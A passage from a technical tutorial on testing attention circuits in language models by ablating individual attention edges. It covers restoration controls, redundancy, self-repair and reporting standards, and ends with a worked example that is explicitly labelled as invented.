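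They had set their criteria beforehand: ablating a single edge had to remove at least 80% of the effect, the control could remove at most 20%, and restoration had to recover at least 70% of the loss.

The control edge and the second sample are stronger evidence than the perfect restoration. Restoring everything that the cut changed directly makes the rest of the run identical to the uncut run, so the effect has to return, and the test mainly confirms that the code works. A more informative test after score masking is to add back only the removed term, $a_{ij} v_j W_O$, and keep the redistributed weights. If the effect returns, the missing content caused the loss. If it doesn't, the redistribution caused at least part of it.

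Restoration across two prompts provides more independent evidence. Khan and colleagues copied the marker vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. They measured the recovery as

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{swapped}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right option over its best competitor. On the held-out options, recovery was 0.14 after layer 15 and 0.70 after layer 16. Restoring the *name* vectors instead recovered 0.86 after layer 15 but nothing after layer 24. The markers therefore read the names in the layers between, which agrees with the knockout although the intervention was entirely different.

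### When the cut changes nothing

A null result may only mean that the edit never ran. A positive control can test for this, either by cutting an edge whose effect is already known or by blocking the last position from attending to any of the prompt. If the control changes the output as expected, the null result may instead be due to information leaking through other layers or tokens, redundancy, or self-repair.

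Cutting several edges together can reveal redundancy. In a second version of their task, Shih and colleagues found no single edge whose removal eliminated more than 24% of the effect, but cutting four edges together eliminated 69%. Of the four, the edge in layer 23 had the smallest effect when cut alone (0.069), yet leaving it out of the joint cut reduced the combined effect by 0.258, more than leaving out any other edge except the strongest. Cutting random sets of four edges removed a median of 0.055 across 1,000 sets, compared with 0.532 for the chosen four.

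The reading of the name in Laya is similarly spread across many heads. No single head changed the rate at which the model followed the name by more than 8.8 points, and ablating the ten best heads lowered that rate only from 75.0% to 66.9% on the held-out options. Across all 448 heads, the attention a head gave to the name didn't predict its effect (rank correlation 0.01).

An edge can also seem unused because another edge has a stronger, opposing effect on the output. Khan and colleagues trained a version of Laya on questions with randomised names, and the model then followed the misplaced name only 11.2% of the time. When they cut the markers' edges to the descriptions, the rate rose to 55.9%. The model was still reading the names, but the descriptions normally had more influence on its answer.

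Self-repair differs from redundancy in that later components change their output after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues) studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters that completed factual statements. For each layer, the paper compared the layer's direct contribution to the predicted token's score with the drop in that score when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though an ablation removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, while late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the predicted token's score, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables components during training, so dropout can't explain the effect.

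Normalisation can cause part of the repair. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before predicting a token, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes some self-repair to this and some to a small number of neurons. Their own explanation is that ablation releases components that already opposed the ablated one. This also fits the Mary-and-John circuit, where all seven later heads that followed their dose rule had already opposed the ablated component.

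A researcher can measure the repair by repeating the ablation with later components fixed at their normal outputs. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses this no-response baseline and measures repair as the difference between its result and that of the ordinary ablation. It also shows that a narrow ablation may not trigger the same repair as a broad one. Ablating whole heads made backup heads contribute more, but removing only the direct input from those heads to the backups did not.

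Backup heads are easier to find after the main heads have been removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for a known backup head in the Mary-and-John circuit. The head contributed 0.07 to the correct name's lead in the normal model and 0.21 after the main heads were removed. Even in the normal model, it gave 29% of its attention to that name. Heads that attend to the tested token but contribute little are therefore good candidates to remove next.

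### When the cut changes a lot

A large drop in the behavior being studied can come from general damage to the model. When Khan and colleagues ablated the 80 heads with the largest effect, the model followed the misplaced name much less often, but its accuracy with the original names also fell from 90.3% to 41.9%. Masking the name edges instead left that accuracy at 90.0%.

This comparison is less strict than it looks, because with the original names the model can choose correctly from either the name or the description. On questions without descriptions, the same masking lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, as expected if masking makes the names harder to read. The best evidence against general damage is that, with swapped names, masking raised the share of held-out questions on which the model chose the right description from 23.1% to 77.5%.

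The largest effect isn't always the most meaningful. When Shih and colleagues ablated random sets of four edges, one set reduced an effect of about 0.78 by 1.022, so the model ended up following the original state.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the cut and judge the size of its effect. That requires:

- the model version, numerical precision and attention implementation
- the query tokens, key tokens, heads and layers, and whether the first position was left uncut
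- the operation as a formula, including whether the row was renormalised
- the attention weight removed, with its spread across prompts
- the metric, its value without the cut, and its room to rise or fall
- how the prompts and edges were chosen, and which data played no part in the choice
- the controls, the properties on which they match, and the number of draws
- the results of the software checks and the restoration
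- the effect under the other method, or the reason for not running it
- confidence intervals based on independent items, including for null results

### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher gives a language model the prompt "The red key opens the chest and the blue key opens the door. To open the door, take the", and the model outputs "blue". The researcher suspects that one head in layer 12 attends from the last position to "blue". The metric is the logit of "blue" minus that of "red", which is 3.00 with no connections cut.

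The head's attention weights are 0.40 on the BOS token, 0.25 on "blue", 0.25 on the first "door" and 0.10 on the other words combined. With an attention weight of 1, these would add 0, 4, 0.4 and −2 to the metric, respectively, so the head contributes 0.90. The first "door" is the control because it has the same weight as "blue" in the same head and comes only four words later.

| Edge cut | Head, weight zeroing | Head, score masking | Model, weight zeroing | Model, score masking |
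|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| "blue" | −0.10 | −0.13 | 2.57 | 2.55 |
| First "door" | 0.80 | 1.07 | 2.96 | 3.07 |

The software checks pass. The attention row sums to 1 after masking and to 0.75 after zeroing, and −0.10 divided by 0.75 is −0.13. The two methods produce similar effects for "blue" because more than half of the freed attention goes to BOS. The control effects have opposite signs because, under masking, a third of the attention removed from "door" goes to "blue". Both control effects are small compared with the effect of cutting "blue".

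The researcher then adds the removed term back to the masked head without changing its weights. The head's output rises from −0.13 to 0.87, which recovers 97% of the loss, so redistribution accounts for very little of the effect.

The head's contribution falls by about 1.0, but the model's metric falls by less than half of that. When the researcher fixes all later components at their normal outputs, the metric drops to 2.00 after zeroing and 1.97 after masking, so the later layers had been offsetting more than half of the loss. The researcher then finds a head in layer 15 that also attends to "blue". Masking that head's edge alone lowers the metric by 0.10, but masking both heads' edges lowers it by 1.25, compared with the 0.55 expected from adding the two separate effects.

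The researcher can now claim that the last position reads "blue" through at least two heads, and that the second partly replaces the first. This claim doesn't extend to other sentences, because only one prompt was tested. The drop of 0.45 from the first cut is less than that edge normally contributes, because the second head was still working and made up for part of the loss.
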